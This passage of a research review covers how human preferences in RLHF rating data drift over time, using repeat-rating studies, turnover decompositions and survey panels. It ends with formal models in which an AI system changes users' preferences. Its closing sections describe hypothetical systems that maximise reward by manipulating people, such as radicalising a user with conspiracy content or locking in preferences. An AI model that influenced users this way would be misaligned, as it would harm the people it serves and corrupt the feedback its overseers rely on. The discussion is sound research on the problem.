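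Averages over 63 people are more precise. The anchor's average rating rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.12 to 1.01) includes zero, so the rise was not statistically significant.

Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the AI system that selected the ideas so that it matched the first round's ratings. The ideas it then chose scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. To correct for drift in the judges' standards, the researchers subtracted the change in the anchor's rating, a method known as difference-in-differences:

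$$(\bar a_2-\bar a_1)-(\bar c_2-\bar c_1)=0.29-0.44=-0.15$$

Here *a* is the average rating of the AI ideas, *c* is the anchor's average rating, and the subscripts give the round. Without rounding, the result is −0.156, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

The paper concludes that the system's apparent gain vanished. A more cautious reading is that the study does not establish whether there was a gain. The anchor data are consistent with no drift in standards, in which case the whole 0.29-point gain was real. But if standards drifted by 1.01 points, the new ideas were about 0.72 points worse.

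Much of this uncertainty comes from using only one anchor per person. The standard error of the anchor's change is about 0.28 points, almost as large as the corrected gain's standard error of 0.31. Using four anchors per person could reduce the 0.28 to 0.14 at best. Zhang and colleagues used one because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes.

The correction also assumes that standards moved equally for the anchor and the AI ideas, but there is some reason to doubt this. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds, so participants rated those twice too. Among ideas that appeared in only one round, the second set scored 0.57 points higher than the first. The overall gain was only 0.29, so the ratings of the repeated AI ideas must have barely changed. This calculation is approximate because the overlap varied between participants. If it is roughly right, the rise in the anchor's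 ratings did not extend to the AI ideas, and subtracting it was a mistake.

The importance that the scientists gave to criteria such as originality and clarity did not change significantly, so some parts of a judgment may be more repeatable than others. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports a clear example over a longer period. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the task after gaps of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between the attempts, corrected for chance, was 0.47–0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17–0.29 for the labels. The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the difference. Other people might not show the same pattern.

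### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

People may also answer inconsistently because they have no preference on the question, rather than one that changed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that RLHF developers should check whether raters have a preference before deciding how to combine their answers. They sort responses into four types and draw on Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question months apart.

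| Type | Meaning | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An answer with no preference behind it | Very different ratings of the same trivial item | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Different ratings when only the wording changes | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
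| Measurement artifact | A product of the task or of careless reading | High ratings for obvious failures, or ratings that depend on order | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not yet firm | Consistent answers across times and wordings | Train on it |

The diagnostics compare a person's answers to the same item asked at different times, in different wordings and in different orders. They also compare the person's answers to related items. They cannot detect when raters interpret a word such as "helpful" differently if each rater applies their own interpretation consistently.

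Ghafouri and colleagues applied the scheme to 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In each case, one person had given the same answer two ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive.

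The examples are convincing, but the proportions are less so. The researchers classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they labeled every greeting a non-attitude. The scheme also has no category for someone who held a firm preference and then changed it. That person's answers would fail the test of consistency over time and could easily be labeled non-attitudes.

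### What a consistency filter removes

The same paper tests the effect of a developer removing inconsistent raters. It uses the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of the requests.

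The paper's appendix gives lower counts for the filter itself. Compared with sampling from all raters, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of 150 labels (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The published figure appears to combine the two counts, which total 28 of 150, or 18.7%. The dataset also contains many borderline requests by design, and their labels flip most easily.

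A more basic problem is that participants rated each request only once, so the filter had to estimate consistency from ratings of different requests. It grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the variance of a person's ratings within a theme with the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Someone who rates five of them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 might give the same ratings a year later, yet this measure would count them as less consistent than someone who rates all five at 90. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

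A filter that used true repeats would avoid this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. But such a filter could still remove people who are changing their minds. Suppose two raters each reverse their choice on 8 of 20 repeated comparisons between a blunt and a gentle answer. One makes four reversals in each direction, while the other always switches from blunt to gentle. Both make the same choice again 60% of the time, so a filter with a 70% threshold would remove both. Yet if reversals were equally likely to go either way, all eight would go in the same direction less than 1% of the time.

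A developer should therefore check the direction of the reversals before removing anyone, and then ask the same questions again, since people who have changed their minds should mostly keep their new answers. This test needs many questions, because someone who answers a two-option question at random over four sessions has a 38% chance of appearing to switch once and stay switched.

Filtering out inconsistent people can also distort the sample of values. In the kidney study, the least consistent people took the most features into account, so removing them would favour people who decide based on only one or two features. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

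### Chatbot answers, days later

Preferences between chatbot answers can be less repeatable than the kidney choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons between two answers after three days, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. When the original preference had been slight, they did so in 58.6% (17 of 29), which is not clearly better than chance. For the other 46 comparisons, the figure works out at 74%. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about as often, although their task was different. Because of these results, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on strong preferences. This gives cleaner data, but someone whose preference is slowly reversing probably passes through a period of slight preferences, which this rule would exclude.

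People may also have a good reason to rate an answer differently later, because by then they have used it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* describes BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer immediately and again when they open an email on a similar topic. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust fell in 32 conversations, rose in 8, and stayed the same in 31. Across all 71, it fell by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale (*p* = 0.045).

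That result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the five qualities tested, and 71 ratings from eight people are not independent. The limits of the scale may also have contributed. All 29 changes in clarity were downward and all 15 changes in harmfulness were upward, as one would expect if most answers had first received the best possible ratings. Nobody re-rated answers without a related email, so we can't tell how much ratings would have fallen anyway.

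The interviews show more clearly why some people reconsidered. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's description, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another found a recipe confusing when they tried to cook it. Both had learned something about the answers, and there is no sign that they had come to value accuracy or clarity more. The later rating is probably the better training label for that answer, but it gives the developer no reason to discount other ratings from the same week. Hindsight bias could also make the original answer seem more obviously wrong than it was.

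### What days or weeks can show about slow moral change

Moral views in a society can take decades to shift, but participants who completed all five sessions of the kidney study took about 201 hours, or just over eight days. If the share of people favouring one patient changed by 10 percentage points per decade, it would move by about 0.02 percentage points in that time, far too little to detect.

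Suppose a study asked 404 people a question with two possible answers, then asked it again later, and a fifth of them changed their answer through inconsistency alone. The standard error of the change in the share choosing either answer would be √(0.2/404), or about 2.2 percentage points. A shift would have to exceed about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If opinion shifted by one point a year, that would take more than four years. Asking many related questions would reduce the time needed to detect a shift.

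Short studies are still necessary, because they measure how much people disagree with themselves when their values have had little time to change. Let *d*₀ be the share of answers that differ after a week and *d* the share that differ after several years. If people are equally inconsistent on both occasions, and a fraction *c* of the underlying preferences has reversed, then

$$d=d_0(1-c)+(1-d_0)\,c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{d-d_0}{1-2d_0}$$

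If 20% of answers differ after a week and 26% after five years, about 10% of the preferences have reversed. Without the one-week figure, a researcher might mistake all 26% for lasting change.

Fewer than a third of the eligible participants in the kidney study completed three sessions, and people who stay in a study for years may differ from those who leave. Repeated questioning can also change people's answers. One BITE user said the surveys had made them more aware that the chatbot tended to be overly affirming, and so more critical of its feedback. Researchers could estimate this effect by adding a comparison group that answers only at the end.

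## Separating value change from rater turnover and annotation artifacts

Asking the same people the same questions rules out turnover, but few labelling projects keep all their raters for long. When raters come and go, an analyst has to estimate how much of a change in the labels comes from who is answering. Demographers and sociologists have studied this problem for decades, because a country's average opinion can shift as its population changes, even if nobody changes their mind.

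### Dividing up the 18-point fall

In the running example, the blunt answer's win rate falls from 60% to 42% over twelve months. Suppose the raters belong to two groups and each rater judges the same number of pairs.

| | Share of raters, start | Share of raters, end | Prefer the blunt answer, start | Prefer the blunt answer, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| Group B | 40% | 70% | 30% | 30% |

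The composition effect is the part of the fall that comes from the change in who is answering. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula for it in 1955. If *s* is a group's share of the raters, *p* its rate of preferring the blunt answer, and *P* the overall rate, then

$$P_2-P_1=\sum_k (s_{k,2}-s_{k,1})\,\frac{p_{k,1}+p_{k,2}}{2}\;+\;\sum_k (p_{k,2}-p_{k,1})\,\frac{s_{k,1}+s_{k,2}}{2}$$

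The first sum is the composition effect. Group A's share falls by 30 points at an average rate of 75%, which lowers the total by 22.5 points. Group B's share rises by 30 points at an average rate of 30%, which adds back 9, for a net fall of 13.5 points. The second sum is change within the groups. Group A's rate drops by 10 points and its average share is 45%, which accounts for the other 4.5 points. Turnover therefore explains three quarters of the 18-point fall.

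Using averages is a convention. With the starting values instead, composition accounts for 15 points and change within group A for 6, and an interaction term subtracts 3 because group A had shrunk by the time its views had changed. Kitagawa also gave a three-part version of this kind.

*Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) points out that the formula needs only group shares and rates, so a labelling vendor could supply the figures without disclosing any rater's choices. It also shows that the formula is a special case of a regression method that economists use to study wage gaps. The regression version is easier to apply when raters differ in several ways at once, such as age, country and experience.

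The 4.5 points may still not come from raters changing their minds. Suppose that half of group A's original raters were editors, who chose the blunt answer 90% of the time, and half were teachers, who chose it 70% of the time. If all the editors leave, group A's rate falls from 80% to 70% even though the teachers judge exactly as before. Treating editors and teachers as separate groups in the formula raises the composition effect to the full 18 points. An analyst can only make this split if the record includes raters' occupations, and raters may also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

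### Cohort replacement in population surveys

The General Social Survey (GSS) has put many of the same questions to samples of American adults since the early 1970s. Older people have since died and younger ones have reached adulthood, which sociologists call cohort replacement. In *Where does social change come from*, Firebaugh objected to the common assumption that public opinion changes only because people change their opinions, and adapted methods like Kitagawa's to separate individual opinion change from cohort replacement in repeated surveys.

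Firebaugh's linear method regresses survey answers on survey year and birth year. The survey-year slope times the length of the period estimates change within cohorts. The birth-year slope times the change in respondents' average birth year estimates the effect of cohort replacement. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applies this method to 39,772 answers to a question about sex between two adults of the same sex. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018.

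| Period | Change within cohorts (points) | Cohort replacement (points) | Observed change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 | +3.5 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 | +17 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 | +27 |
| Whole period | +27.2 | +17.4 | +47 |

The estimates suggest that two opposite movements nearly cancelled out until 1991, so opinion looked almost static. The estimates for that period are rough. They add up to 0.2 points, while the observed rise was 3.5, a mismatch that is possible because a straight-line model does not have to reproduce the observed change exactly. The method also cannot fully separate ageing from the other two influences, because a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year.

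This attitude is unusual in how much of the change happened within cohorts. Davis (2010), in *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement*, examined 178 GSS variables and concluded that cohort replacement was by far the strongest driver of change. There are other exceptions. *Surging Environmentalism* (Kanagy, Humphrey and Firebaugh, 1994) found that concern for the environment rose between 1980 and 1990 mainly because all cohorts became more concerned. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* shows that cohort replacement and change within cohorts both contributed to the decline in support for laws against interracial marriage, in proportions that varied over time. Outside the US, *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* reports that, of the World Values Survey questions it examined, answers to the one on homosexuality changed most consistently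 across countries.

Kranjac and Wagmiller describe change within cohorts as individual change, but the GSS data they used come from different people in each survey. A birth cohort also loses members through death and gains them through immigration, so it can hide turnover just as group A can. Only a panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, shows whether individuals changed.

### Lasting change in individuals

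Between 2006 and 2014, the GSS interviewed three panels of adults, each of them three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used them to compare two accounts of how people answer. In the active updating model, a person's new answer becomes the starting point for later ones. In the settled dispositions model, people have a fixed leaning, and departures from it are temporary. With *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ for a person's three answers, they fitted

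$$E(y_3)=\alpha+\varphi\beta\,y_2+(1-\varphi)\beta\,y_1$$

If dispositions are settled, the first two answers predict the third equally well and φ is 0.5. If people update, the second answer predicts it better than the first and φ moves towards 1. The parameter β measures how predictable the third answer is overall.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating for 75 of 183 items, about 40%. They estimate that less than 1% of the sample changed in a lasting way on most items, and no more than 5% on any item. One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews, and 147 of those gave the new answer again in the third. If all 257 were merely wavering, about half of them, or 129, would be expected to repeat the new answer, because a waverer's less usual answer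 is as likely to have come first as second. Kiley and Vaisey count the additional 18 as evidence of lasting change.

The subtraction probably undercounts permanent changes, since some people who changed for good are also among the 129. If *x* people changed permanently and the other 257 − *x* kept their new answer half the time, *x* is 37. That is 1.6% of the sample, which is twice the published figure but still small.

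A more serious limitation is that φ does not respond to a shift that moves everybody equally, because α absorbs it. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) addressed this with models that also let the average answer change between interviews. Analysing each panel separately gave 536 combinations of question and panel. Settled-disposition models fitted better in 71% of these and updating models in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. A model with no lasting individual change and no change in averages fitted 83.4% of the combinations acceptably.

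Attitudes to gay rights were again an exception, with all six items showing updating in the 2020 analysis. Kiley and Vaisey attribute this to the issue's prominence and to politicians' endorsements of same-sex marriage during those years. They attribute the national change in support for legalising marijuana mainly to cohort replacement, because the panels showed only weak updating on that question. The evidence on gay rights is less decisive in the 2021 analysis, where the evidence favoured updating in all three panels only for reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars.

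Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ. The high value came from the one panel in which the president changed between the first and second interviews, where φ was 0.95. In the panel that fell entirely within Barack Obama's presidency, it was 0.57. When the president changed, the same question referred to a different administration. Something similar happens when a company asks raters every month whether "the assistant" is too blunt and replaces the assistant halfway through the year.

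Later work disputes how far these findings extend. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that short panels miss changes that follow major life transitions, and uses six long-running panels to allow for both early influences and later change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change when they should ask how much they change. The earlier and later findings may be compatible. If a different 1% of people changed permanently every two years, a four-year panel would find very little change, but about 10% of people would have changed after twenty years.

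More interviews per person also help to distinguish lasting change from wavering. Vaisey's 2023 talk *How common is opinion change* used a panel with up to 17 interviews per person and counted a change as real if someone crossed the midpoint of a scale and did not cross back. This rule also counts people who first crossed in the final interview and had no chance to cross back. Vaisey concluded that most contemporary cultural change comes from cohort replacement, but that a prominent issue such as gay rights may be different.

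These surveys are a reason to doubt that group A in the running example simply changed its mind. Its rate fell by 10 points in a year, while attitudes to same-sex relationships, which changed exceptionally fast, moved by about 1.3 points a year within cohorts from 2002 to 2018. Preferences about a chatbot's tone may well be less settled than moral views, but a developer who sees a group change this quickly should first look for hidden turnover or a change in the task.

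### Tools for labelling projects

The simplest precaution is to keep some raters from one batch to the next. In the example with editors and teachers, the teachers' own earlier choices would show that none of them had changed. This overlap lets the developer distinguish turnover from change among the raters who stayed, but not a change in their values from the effect of new instructions, which they also received. To generalise to the raters who left, the developer must assume they would have changed in the same way, which is doubtful if some left because they disliked the new instructions.

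With rater identities, an analyst can use the whole record by adding rater effects to the model. For the choice between a blunt and a gentle answer, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{blunt})}{P(\text{gentle})}=\theta_t+u_i+\lambda_v$$

where θ_t is the preference that raters share in month *t*, *u_i* is rater *i*'s lasting lean towards bluntness, and λ_v is the effect of version *v* of the instructions. The model separates a change in the mix of raters from a movement that they share. It assumes that each person's lean stays fixed, so if only a few raters change their minds, part of their change will look like a small shift in everyone.

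The model also needs overlap between old and new raters. If a company replaces every rater at once, adding 1 to all the newcomers' leans and subtracting 1 from every later θ_t leaves every probability the same. Software will often produce an estimate anyway by assuming that rater leans average zero in every batch. This assumes that the new raters are like the old ones on average, but the analyst needs to find out whether that is true.

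Batch linking relies on shared material, and testing organisations use it to compare scores from different exams. Suppose that two batches with different raters have several pairs of answers in common, and that a separate Bradley-Terry fit for each batch gives these results:

| Pair | Score difference, batch 1 | Score difference, batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pair 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Shared pair 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
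| Shared pair 3 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Blunt minus gentle | 0.41 | −0.32 |

The first three differences have all halved, as they would if the second batch's raters had the same preferences but chose less consistently. The same halving would have reduced the blunt answer's lead to about 0.2, but the lead has reversed, which lower consistency alone cannot explain. Linking can therefore separate a general change in consistency from a change on particular pairs. It assumes that preferences on the shared pairs have stayed the same. If those pairs also differ in gentleness, linking may remove some of the change the developer is looking for.

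People's answers can change because they read a question differently, even if their preferences stay the same. Psychologists say that a question has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying attitude have the same probability of giving each answer, regardless of their group or when they answer. To test for it, an analyst matches people on their answers to the other questions and checks whether their answers to this one still differ by group. For example, two groups might make nearly the same choices on nine questions about tone, but on a tenth, about which answer is "more professional", 80% of one group and 40% of the other choose the blunt answer. The groups probably understand "professional" differently. The test can separate a difference in interpretation from a general difference in preference only if most of the questions mean the same thing to both groups. If every question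 uses a word that the groups understand differently, the difference in interpretation will look like a difference in preference.

A project can store the guideline version and task format with every label. Developers can then separate the effect of each new version from other changes by introducing it gradually. If a randomly chosen half of the raters receive the new version a week early, and during that week they choose the blunt answer 48% of the time while the others choose it 55% of the time, the new version accounts for a difference of about 7 points, apart from chance. This assumes that raters follow the version they were given and do not discuss the new one with colleagues.

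Changes in annotation format also need to be separated from value change. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students judge pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's RLHF data, both by rating each answer alone and by comparing the two directly. A student's ratings implied the same result (one answer, the other or neither) as their direct comparison in 60% of cases, about as often as two different students agreed when both compared directly (59%). Some of the mismatch between formats must be ordinary inconsistency, but the study can't show how much because nobody repeated the task in the same format. A company that switches from ratings to comparisons should still expect many labels to change for that reason alone.

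### Training, timing and strain

Even when the raters and the instructions stay the same, the work can change how people judge. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 174 others, then the first 30 again. On average, only 65% of the labels for a given technique were the same the second time. Annotators kept the label "liking" in 41% of cases and otherwise often replaced it with a more specific one. The total number of technique labels on the repeated texts hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, so a developer who tracked only the total would have seen no drift.

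Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes as growing competence, especially among the psychologists and communication experts, who gave more detailed answers the second time. They also found that the later labels were slightly better for teaching language models the task. With 30 examples, a model's overlap with the test labels was 0.536, compared with 0.521 for the earlier labels. But the test labels came from the middle phase, after a session in which organisers answered annotators' questions, and the earlier labels came from before that session. The later labels may therefore match the test better because they follow the same conventions. Following these conventions is probably an improvement when a task has definitions to learn, but if the aim is to record what ordinary people prefer, a rater who has learned the developer's categories may have become less representative.

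Agreement between annotators can vary greatly with when they label. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied three students who labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral or one of two categories for unclear cases. Their chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart.

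Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend scheduling annotators to work on the same texts at the same time. This may help less than those figures suggest, because the long gaps were concentrated in the later batches, when the students had exams and deadlines and two of them were giving longer runs of identical labels. The near-perfect agreement between labels given within a minute of each other might also reflect conversation between students working together, although they couldn't see one another's labels. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would be a fairer test. A developer who sees agreement fall should still check the work schedule before concluding that raters' values have diverged.

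Raters' working conditions may also change what they prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained stress may come to favour answers that comfort and validate. They offer this as a hypothesis and propose an audit, but have no data from raters. If stress affects a fraction *f* of judgments and shifts the preference rate in those judgments by δ, the overall rate moves by *f*δ. For example, if half of group A's judgments were made under stress, and stress lowered the preference for bluntness by 20 points, group A's rate would fall by 10 points, from 80% to 70%. That would account for all of the within-group change in the Kitagawa formula.

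Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this bias, because the errors are all in the same direction. Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. For equal clusters of *n* raters whose judgments have correlation ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

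The audit would use rater identities and timestamps to look for preferences that drift within a session, or that move in many raters at once after a change of rubric, model or vendor. If the distribution of labels is stable after controlling for topic, model version and rubric, the hypothesis loses support. A shift that coincides with a new rubric could equally come from the rubric. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers. The proposed pilot would measure answer style in three versions of an open model, so it could test the measuring method but could not show that stressed raters caused any differences it found.

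### Turnover as a reason to update

Whether a developer should remove the composition effect depends on whom the raters are supposed to represent. If a vendor happened to hire more people from group B, the 13.5 points reflect the vendor's hiring and should not affect the model. If the raters are meant to represent a public that is itself changing, the data should include some turnover. Citizens who reach adulthood join that public, so a model trained only on the original raters' views would gradually stop representing it.

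Survey researchers handle this by weighting each group according to its share of the target population. In the running example, suppose group A made up 60% of both the public and the raters at the start.

| Population represented at the end of the year | Group A's share | Preference for the blunt answer |
|---|---|---|
| The raters as hired | 30% | 42% |
| The public, if unchanged | 60% | 54% |
| The public, if half of it now belongs to group A | 50% | 50% |

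The same judgments can favor the gentle answer, favor the blunt one, or produce a tie, depending on how the groups are weighted. Each group's share of the population has to come from a source outside the preference record, such as a census. Weighting also assumes that the raters in each group judge as other members of that group would, which is uncertain when all the raters are paid annotators.

A company might prefer its model to represent its current users, but its product affects which people remain users. If a gentle chatbot drives away people who like blunt answers, the remaining users will favour gentleness more strongly on average, and a model fitted to their preferences will become gentler still, even if no individual's preferences have changed.

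## Formal models in which the AI system changes the person's preferences

A chatbot can change individual users' preferences, and it can also shift the average preference by driving some users away. Formal models of the first effect describe what a system would do if it pursued a given goal perfectly and knew how people would respond. Researchers can use these models to prove that a reasonable-sounding goal sometimes goes wrong, but not to estimate how often it does in practice.

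### People who are still learning what they want

In the simplest case, a person's values are fixed but the person does not fully know them yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a robot that helps someone with a bandit problem, in which the person learns how rewarding each option is by trying it. The robot sees which options the person chooses, but not the rewards. The person's early choices are therefore poor evidence of what they want, and methods that assume people already know their preferences can fail.

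Chan and colleagues found that people who do better alone are not always easier for a robot to help. Suppose someone returns to a restaurant after every good meal and goes elsewhere after every bad one. They will abandon a good restaurant after one unlucky meal, but the robot can infer from their choices exactly how each meal went. Someone who goes by the average of all past meals may choose better alone and still reveal less. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) lets the robot see what kind of reward each choice produced, so it only has to learn how much the person values each kind.

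In both models the true rewards never change, so the robot should follow changes in behaviour that come from better information. The forum post *Heroin model* describes a harder case, in which an AI system can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. If forced to take it, the person will desperately seek out more, but if left alone they will make a moderate effort to avoid it. If the system infers preferences from what the person does next, forcing the drug on them produces strong evidence that they want it.

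### The parts of a DR-MDP

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and one reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues replaces the one reward function with a family of them:

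$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

- *S* is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states θ that the person could be in, each with its own reward function.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI system.
- *T*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to world state *s′* and cognitive state θ′. The system's influence on the person enters the model here.
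- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the score that the person would give a step if they judged it in cognitive state θ.

A person in one cognitive state can judge what happens in another. For example, someone can object today to being manipulated tomorrow, even if they would be happy with it then. In practice, Carroll and colleagues take *R*_θ to be the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would produce from a person in state θ, including any biases the method fails to remove.

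### Bob and the conspiracy content

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it puts Bob in an "influenced" state for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state, where he also starts. His scores depend on which state he judges from:

| Bob's state when judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
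| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's state at that step and adds up the scores over a horizon of *H* steps. Doing nothing throughout scores 10*H*. Showing the content throughout scores −100 for the first step and +100 for each later one, for a total of 100*H* − 200.

| Horizon (steps) | Always do nothing | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
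| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob therefore yields more total reward when the horizon is at least three steps. But if he scored the content at only +5 after being influenced, showing it would never increase the total, because the reward per step would be lower than when he is left alone.

Natural Bob would score ten steps of conspiracy content at −1,000, and influenced Bob would score them at +1,000. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, as in this example.

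### Why a larger state does not settle the question

An engineer could make θ part of the world state, so that one reward function covers both of Bob's states of mind, but would still have to decide which score to enter for each step. The obvious choice is the score from Bob's current state, which leads the system to influence him. The engineer could instead enter natural Bob's score at every step, which would also give a single reward function.

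Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this point. For any rule that scores a whole sequence of events, including the person's changing states of mind, there is an ordinary MDP with the same best policies. This MDP stores the full history in the state and awards the entire score at the last step. An ordinary MDP can therefore express every answer to the question of who should judge, so switching to one does not help to choose an answer.

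The rewards may also contain too little information to make this choice. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of radicalising Bob, but the two examples have the same probabilities and rewards, so any formula that uses only the states, actions, probabilities and rewards must give the same answer for both.

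One could object that the model omits facts that distinguish the two cases, such as whether the content is true. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on incomplete descriptions, but they doubt that anyone could include every morally relevant fact in a system meant for open-ended use. Even if the facts were included, a developer would have to decide which of them matter.

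### Comparing scores from different states of mind

Philosophers and economists dispute whether a point awarded in one state of mind is worth the same as a point awarded in another. The argument that the system's influence was good for Bob if he gains 100 points at every later step assumes that the points are worth the same.

Carroll and colleagues show how much depends on that assumption with an example in which both of a person's reward functions rank doing nothing above influence. In the original state, doing nothing scores 5 and influencing the person scores 0. In the influenced state, they score 25 and 20. Over ten steps, doing nothing throughout earns 50 points, while influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping earns 185. The system therefore influences the person, contrary to the ranking in both reward functions, because both actions score higher in the influenced state.

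Another defence is that if natural Bob cared enough, he would report a loss greater than 100 points when he faced a long campaign of influence. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep outbidding each other forever. This is a good reply as long as the scores come from what people report, but it would be weaker if someone had an independent measure of how well Bob's life was going.

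### Derek the poet and reward lock-in

A system that judges everything by the person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he is not pursuing it. His AI assistant can motivate him to start. Once he is a poet, he will find that he dislikes it.

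Derek's initial reward function favours the life of a poet, so an assistant that maximises it encourages him to start and keep writing, which changes his preferences as a side effect. He now scores each step at −10, so after 20 steps his total is −200 by his current reward function, even though the assistant is still succeeding by his original one. Carroll and colleagues point out that one could construct examples where the person becomes arbitrarily unhappy.

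The same objective can also prevent people from changing, an effect Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already in the influenced state when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he returned to his natural state, the system would influence him again, against the wishes he has in that state.

Another example is based on the cooking game Overcooked, in which a robot and a person prepare soup together. Besides the team's score, the person gets a reward of θ for each onion they deliver and 1−θ for each plate. Every onion moves θ halfway to 1, and every plate halves it. Someone who initially cares only about plates (θ = 0) would reach θ = 0.5 after one onion. A robot that serves the initial preference therefore has a reason to stop the person from trying onions, even when an onion would help the team. A robot that serves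 the person's current preference might instead block the plates until the person learned to like onions, because each soup takes three onions but only one plate.

Retraining the reward model on new comparisons, as Meta and Anthropic did, does not necessarily end lock-in. If the developer asked Bob for new comparisons while he was in the influenced state, he would choose more conspiracy content, and the new reward model would reward it just as the old one did.

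### Influence and the inaction policy

To say that a system influenced someone, one needs an account of what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, written π_noop, under which the system always does nothing. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequences of cognitive states they might go through:

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

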